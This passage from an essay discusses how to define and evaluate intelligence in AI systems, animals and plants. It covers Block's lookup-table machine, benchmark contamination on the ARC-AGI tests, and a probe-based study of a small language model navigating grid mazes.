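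This is a good argument against a universal threshold for generality, but the word "narrow" is still useful. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) describes a stronger, pluralist position that different forms of intelligence may be too alien to one another to rank. That goes too far as a general rule because, as with the component scores, an agent that does at least as well as another on every task and better on some ranks higher whatever the weights.

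### Odd failures

A ridiculous mistake by a supposedly general system looks like proof that it isn't general. Image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, make many such mistakes. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, and a classifier that labelled the original correctly will get the altered version wrong. Some critics took this as evidence that these programs had never learned the concepts behind their labels. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called crediting them with concepts "overattribution".

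Chilson and Schwitzgebel offer another explanation, drawing on a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the altered pictures that people can't see. On this account, the classifier uses real information in the picture, but not what a person would use. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to flight, which evolved separately in several groups of animals, whose different wings do a similar job but fail in different conditions.

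If intelligence has many dimensions, a silly mistake such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle shows only that a system has a blind spot. The mistake seems damning when intelligence is treated as a single quantity, because the system would then have to be far below any human. People have blind spots too, and nobody treats optical illusions as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test shows only one strength.

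Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim only that such errors prove nothing "on their own". If an evaluator explained away every failure as a blind spot, no result could count against a system. General ability consists of succeeding at many tasks, so failures across many tasks are evidence that a system lacks it. A picture designed to fool a classifier shows that the classifier has a weakness, but not how often it will misclassify ordinary photographs. Evaluators can vary the task around a failure to find out how large the blind spot is. For example, if an agent can't book trains on one website because of an unusual menu, they can test whether it also fails on other websites with menus.

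### Demanding too much

An evaluator concerned only with excluding systems as simple as thermostats may set a standard that only something humanlike can meet. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. Humans can't detect electric fields in water, dodge softballs while hovering, or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Calling a self-driving car unintelligent because it does badly at chess would be as unfair as judging human intelligence by how well we do in the sea compared with dolphins.

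They propose the terms *familiar intelligence*, for systems that think or act like us, and *strange intelligence*, for those that don't. An octopus is stranger than a dog, and AI is the strangest case so far. The terms are openly centred on humans, which they consider more honest than presenting a human standard as a neutral one. They also expect the mistake to have practical consequences. People who wait for a machine to match humans at everything may fail to notice one that far exceeds them in some areas but is still incompetent in others.

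A capable system can also look inert because it acts slowly. Trewavas blames much of the low opinion of plants on people's inability to see them move without time-lapse photography. The pea experiment allowed for this by using two-hour sessions instead of the seconds or minutes that would suit an animal. A test of any unfamiliar system needs a similar check that the system can detect the signals and produce the responses within the time allowed.

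Testing a system on human tasks can still be reasonable. A company that wants to automate office work has good reason to give office work most of the weight in its tests. The result would measure how useful the system is in an office, so it would be a mistake to call it a measure of general intelligence.

### Wording the verdict

An evaluator who has to write all this up can choose between a threshold, degrees and a profile.

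A threshold suits a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a product may be advertised as intelligent. Since there is no natural threshold for generality, the evaluator should publish the list of tasks and the pass mark before testing, and say what the label is for. It also helps to try a second reasonable list. If the verdict changes, the system is a borderline case, and the report should say so.

Degrees of intelligence work well for comparing similar systems, such as two versions of a thermostat or an agent before and after an update, but they are much less informative about systems that do different things. Deciding whether a crab is more or less intelligent than AlphaGo requires choosing between lists like those in the table.

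An evaluator can report a profile of separate scores instead of deciding whether a narrow or simple system counts as intelligent. Palanca-Castan and colleagues describe AlphaGo as high in access to information and in processing but low in behavioural space, and a forest's network of trees and fungi as high in access to information and behavioural space but weak in processing. An average would hide this difference. Evaluators can also score goal-directedness, flexibility and adaptivity separately, and name the domain in which they measured each one. The entry for a chess program that learns might be "strongly goal-directed, flexible and adaptive in chess; not tested elsewhere", and the entry for a self-adjusting thermostat might be "keeps one room at a set temperature and corrects for wear". Readers can then decide whether to call either system intelligent without being misled about what it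 can do.

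## Checking how the behaviour was produced

A system that performs well on many tasks can still get credit for an ability it lacks. Suppose an agent finds a sensible coach for each of the fifty rail closures in a flexibility test. It may have worked out each journey from the timetables, or it may have seen the same closures in training and stored the answers. Its behaviour in the test is the same either way, but an agent that relies on stored answers will probably fail when a different line closes. Some philosophers conclude that a definition of intelligence has to mention how a system produces its behaviour.

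### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the best-known argument for this view. It attacks a definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. The word "capacity" makes the definition harder to refute, since a clever person who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid still has the capacity. Block then describes a machine that has it too:

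1. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words.
2. They keep the conversations in which one party's replies are all sensible.
3. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence.
4. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

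In Block's view, the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. Similarly, if a chess player faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, the games are brilliant but are no evidence that the copier plays well.

A larger table would also satisfy the definition of intelligence as goal-directed, flexible and adaptive behaviour. Block argues that an intelligent being's senses could register only a finite number of patterns in a given time, so a table could in principle control a robot in every situation. Such a table could appear to learn, because the machine looks up the whole conversation so far. If someone corrects it in the second minute, its replies for the rest of the hour can take the correction into account.

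The table grows extremely fast. Block starts from George Miller's estimate that there are 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. Each extra sentence multiplies the number of possible conversations by 10^15. Six sentences give 10^90 conversations, which is more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. An hour's conversation of 100 sentences gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500. Storing only one reply to each remark would save space, because only the other person's 50 sentences would multiply the total, but the table would still need 10^750 entries.

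If the argument succeeds, no pattern of behaviour guarantees intelligence. According to Western University, most philosophers accept that conclusion. Behaviour could still be excellent evidence of intelligence. Nor do intelligent systems all have to work as people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films but whose minds work quite differently, and thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. The lookup machine, by contrast, is too simple in its processing to count as intelligent. Block admits to having little idea of what richer processing intelligence requires.

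### Whether an impossible machine matters

Coelho Mollo replies that Block's machine is impossible under the laws of nature, and that we should expect a working test to fail in contrived cases. Block had already argued that because behaviourists were defining a concept, a machine only has to be conceivable to refute them. This argument works against a strict definition but not against a working test. Block also considers settling for a working test, but objects that nobody had given any reason to think a behavioural notion of intelligence would be useful to science. Coelho Mollo's five desiderata are an attempt to give such a reason.

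A finite table also fails recognisably, on any question it has no entry for. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, can't give the answer to 13 × 12 (*Representation in large language models*, 2025). In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) uses arithmetic to show that a finite rulebook able to answer every question in Chinese must contain general procedures, because there are infinitely many sums and a table would need an entry for each. Even ten-digit numbers form nearly 10^20 pairs, so if a system correctly multiplies whichever pairs an evaluator picks, that is strong evidence that it isn't just looking up answers.

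Short tests with a standard form provide much weaker evidence. A false-belief task, for example, tests whether someone realises that another person believes something untrue, and a system needs very few stored answers to pass one. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) defends behavioural tests as a way to learn about internal processes, but accepts that a lookup table could pass a false-belief task.

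A machine can mislead people without a complete table. Block describes a program of about 200 lines, written by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in the 1960s, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone mentioned being afraid of their father, it might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Block suggests that a modest table combined with tricks like this might converse as well as most people, since people misread things and get bored. Such a machine might be physically possible, so an evaluator couldn't dismiss it as easily as one with a complete table.

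### When a real model has practised for the test

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that GPT-4 can seem to philosophers like a thought experiment come to life, in which a machine looks up its replies in a table. A language model isn't such a table, but it can store answers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a network that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. It first memorised its training examples, then learned a general procedure, and finally lost the memorised answers. An evaluator who tested it only on those examples would have seen good results both before and after it learned the procedure.

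In the first two versions of the ARC Prize Foundation's test, a system sees grids of digits and has to infer the rule that turns one grid into another. The benchmark displays each digit as a colour, but the foundation's instructions to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its written reasoning, which are the correct colours. The foundation takes this as a strong sign that the model was trained on a lot of ARC data.

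That seems right, but Gemini 3 could have learned the colour code from the public puzzles. Knowing the code doesn't show that it had seen the private puzzles used for official scores, or that it solved any of them from memory.

A model can gain an unfair advantage without seeing any of the private puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the cycle over millions of puzzles. Every private puzzle would then closely resemble one the model had practised. The foundation believes this has happened with both earlier versions of its test, whether or not anyone intended it. The scores don't show how much difference it made. Faisal reports that the winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026, which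 could reflect better reasoning, practice on similar puzzles or both.

The reply about contrived cases doesn't apply here, because a commercial model trained on near-copies of a test is an ordinary product. But the problem is with the test, not the behavioural definition. Flexibility includes coping with new circumstances, and whether they are new to a system depends on its training. An evaluator therefore needs to know what the system trained on, which is a fact about its history and not its mechanism. If the developer won't disclose this, the evaluator can use tasks that differ in kind from anything public, as the foundation now recommends. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence of flexibility because the private games are designed to differ from the public ones.

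Evaluators can also read what a model writes while it works. ARC Prize records the reasoning in every ARC-AGI-3 run, and used these records to study how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 went wrong. Reading the model's reasoning also revealed Gemini 3's colour names. But written reasoning is itself behaviour, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that what models write is sometimes a poor match for what they do.

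### Comparing an agent's moves with the best route

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues examined both the behaviour and the internal activity of one agent. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a map made of text symbols and asked it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes, with ten grids for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities. The agent attempted each grid ten times, for 3,000 attempts in total. A route-finding program worked out the shortest routes, and a move counted as correct if it followed one of them.

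The agent made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. The researchers then rotated the grids, reflected them, swapped rows with columns, or exchanged the start and the goal, all of which kept the difficulty the same. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a significant difference to any measure of performance. A lack of significance doesn't prove that two results are equal, but the estimated differences were also small. These results are good evidence of tolerance to these changes, and they count against the idea that the agent relied on a habit such as preferring to move right.

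The agent was less good at ignoring objects that looked useful. With a useless key in the grid, 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. But about 97 per cent of all its moves were optimal, so only around 2 per cent were mistakes towards the key. Even random moves in an open grid would bring it closer to any given square roughly half the time.

A further experiment gives clearer evidence of a bias. The researchers built grids with two equally short routes and put a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67 per cent of its attempts, whereas an agent with no preference would have done so in about half. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of these attempts, compared with 76 per cent in identical grids without the key. With only about 100 attempts of each kind, this five-point difference could easily be due to chance.

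### Reading a map from the model's activity

To find out whether the agent's wrong moves came from misreading the grid, Arghal and colleagues looked at the model's *activations*, the numbers each layer of the network computes as it processes text. They used a *probe*, a small separate network trained to extract a particular fact from those numbers.

1. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of the instructions, just before the model began to reason.
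2. They gave the probe these activations and the coordinates of one square, and trained it to identify the square as wall, open floor, agent or goal.
3. For a new grid, they applied the probe to every square and combined the results into a map.
4. They worked out the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with the agent's actual moves.

The maps were coarse, and the probe was bad at finding walls. But its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two steps off on average, even in the largest grids. A simpler *linear* probe, which can only add up weighted activations, identified just 39 per cent of squares in a setting where the more complex probe identified 76. The difference matters because a complex probe can compute more of the map itself, which makes it harder to know how much was already in the model.

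| Grid size | Agent's moves that were correct on the real grid | Agent's moves that were correct on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% |

Most of the agent's moves made sense on the decoded maps, and the maps could explain more than half of its mistakes. But at every grid size, the real grid predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did. In the smallest grids, 87 per cent of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were correct on the real one. An agent relying on the decoded map would have needed remarkable luck to do this, so it probably had better information than the probe recovered.

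Arghal and colleagues suggest that the problem arose partly because they picked one position each for the agent and the goal, although the probe often marked several neighbouring squares. When they allowed three to ten candidate positions for each, the decoded maps accounted for more of the agent's moves than the real grid did. This is weak support for their explanation, because extra candidates give a move more ways to count as correct.

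The researchers also trained probes to predict the agent's next ten moves at once. The best probes predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activations recorded before the model reasoned, and 66.5 per cent from those recorded afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. For predicting all of the next five moves correctly, the best result was 7.3 per cent, using activations from before the reasoning, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat because routes often continue in the same direction. Still, larger probes didn't do consistently better, which suggests that the probes weren't simply solving the mazes themselves.

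After the model had reasoned, its next move was easier to decode, but the map and its longer plans were harder to decode. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from representing the surroundings to choosing an action. The information about the map and longer plans may also have moved to a part of the network that the probes didn't examine.

### What probes cannot prove

*Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes what information a model encodes from how the model computes and uses it. A probe provides evidence only about encoding. The grid was in the agent's instructions, so we would expect its activations to contain some trace of the grid even if the agent didn't use it.

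Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Arghal and colleagues tried this with *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run into another. They chose pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves. Copying the activations of a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Copying those of every layer at once did change it, at least when done at the description of the grid or just before the answer.

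Copying every layer replaces everything the model has computed about a grid. This is almost the same as showing it a different grid, so we would expect the move to change. The result therefore doesn't show that the model used the particular map that the probe recovered. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link, and suggest that the relevant information is spread over many layers. They cite stronger evidence from Li and colleagues (2023), who studied a model trained on the board game Othello and found an internal representation of the board that did affect the model's moves.

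The researchers trained the probes on grids without keys, so the probes also can't show whether the agent had a minor goal of collecting keys or just wrongly treated the key as useful. Probes that tested whether the model represented the key as useful might help distinguish between these explanations. Even then, the results would cover one model in one simple kind of task.

### Keeping the definition behavioural

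One policy is to define intelligence by behaviour alone and use internal evidence only to predict untested behaviour. This is close to the approach of Coelho Mollo, who first identifies intelligent systems by their behaviour and then asks how they produce it.

For example, suppose researchers find signs that the agent that coped with fifty rail closures retrieves stored journeys instead of consulting the timetables. They predict that it will fail when the timetable changes, and the evaluator tests this. If the agent fails, it loses marks for flexibility because of its behaviour. If it succeeds, the researchers have misunderstood its mechanism, and it keeps its score.

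This policy keeps the definition neutral between kinds of system. An octopus, an open model and a commercial model whose developer keeps its activations secret can all take the same tests, and the definition leaves open whether different mechanisms can produce intelligence. The policy also requires internal evidence to make successful predictions. There is some reason to think it can, since *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Huang, Tao and colleagues whose title reports that internal causal mechanisms "robustly predict" how language models behave on inputs unlike those they trained on. The decoded maps of GPT-OSS-20B would not yet meet this requirement, because the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the maps did.

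The main drawback of scoring behaviour alone is that Block's machine would count as intelligent if anyone could build it. A more practical drawback is that evaluators may have good evidence of a weakness from a system's internals but no safe or affordable way to test for it. The behavioural score then stays high for the time being, and evaluators need to report the predicted failure separately.

### Making the process part of the definition

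The alternative is to count behaviour as intelligent only if a suitable process produced it, though it is difficult to specify that process. This criterion excludes the lookup machine and credits its jokes to the people who wrote them. It would also let an evaluator give an agent a lower score for relying on stored answers, even if the agent had not yet failed at anything.

Dennett suggested to Block that an intelligent system must avoid an exponential explosion, in which each further step of a task multiplies the resources required. Block replied that if the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough to pass the test, some version of the lookup machine may qualify. But if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, because our minds may only postpone it.

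Choi proposes a more exact condition based on a system's size:

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

- **I(S)** is the system's *intelligence density*.
- **N(S)** is the number of independent outputs it can produce, meaning outputs that don't help to predict one another.
- **C(S)** is the length in bits of a full description of the system.

A table of the 100 products of single digits needs about 700 bits, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. A table of replies to every possible 100-word conversation, with a 10,000-word vocabulary, has 10^400 entries and a density of about 10^−400. Choi counts a system as *knowing* a subject only if it can produce ever more outputs while its description stays the same length. A short program that multiplies numbers of any length meets this condition, but a table doesn't, because it needs another entry for each new product or reply.

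This condition applies equally to brains, chips and paper, but it has odd results. Under it, a general program for addition knows addition, but a circuit that adds 64-bit numbers doesn't, because handling longer numbers would take more circuitry. Yet the two give identical answers to every sum that fits the circuit. An evaluator would also need to know the length of a system's description, which is hard to find out for a secret commercial model and harder for a brain. Choi accepts that the answer for a brain depends on whether one describes its synapses or its molecules.

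Other cases call for further conditions. Block imagines a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in someone's body and so replies exactly as that person would. It doesn't look up its answers, and it may avoid the combinatorial explosion that a lookup table faces. Block suspects that this computer isn't intelligent either, but only sketches an argument. Someone who thinks a perfect simulation of a thinker would itself think will reject any condition that excludes the computer, and no behavioural test could settle the disagreement.

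The definition stays more neutral if it forbids one process than if it requires one. Block forbids only extremely simple processing, so the Martians still count as intelligent. Requiring an internal map, for example, would exclude many more systems in advance. Coelho Mollo thinks that the most general and flexible behaviour may depend on representations that a system can store, reuse and combine, somewhat like words in a language. But maps may be enough for behaviour such as finding one's way, and simpler structures may be enough for less flexible behaviour. If so, the definition could not require any single kind of representation.

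For now, the behavioural policy is better for evaluating real systems. Arghal and colleagues had full access to a small model in a simple maze and still couldn't establish how it chose its moves. A definition that depended on the process would leave almost every system unclassified, including most animals. Ruling out pure lookup would do little harm, but it would rarely change the result, because an evaluator can usually detect stored answers by changing the task.
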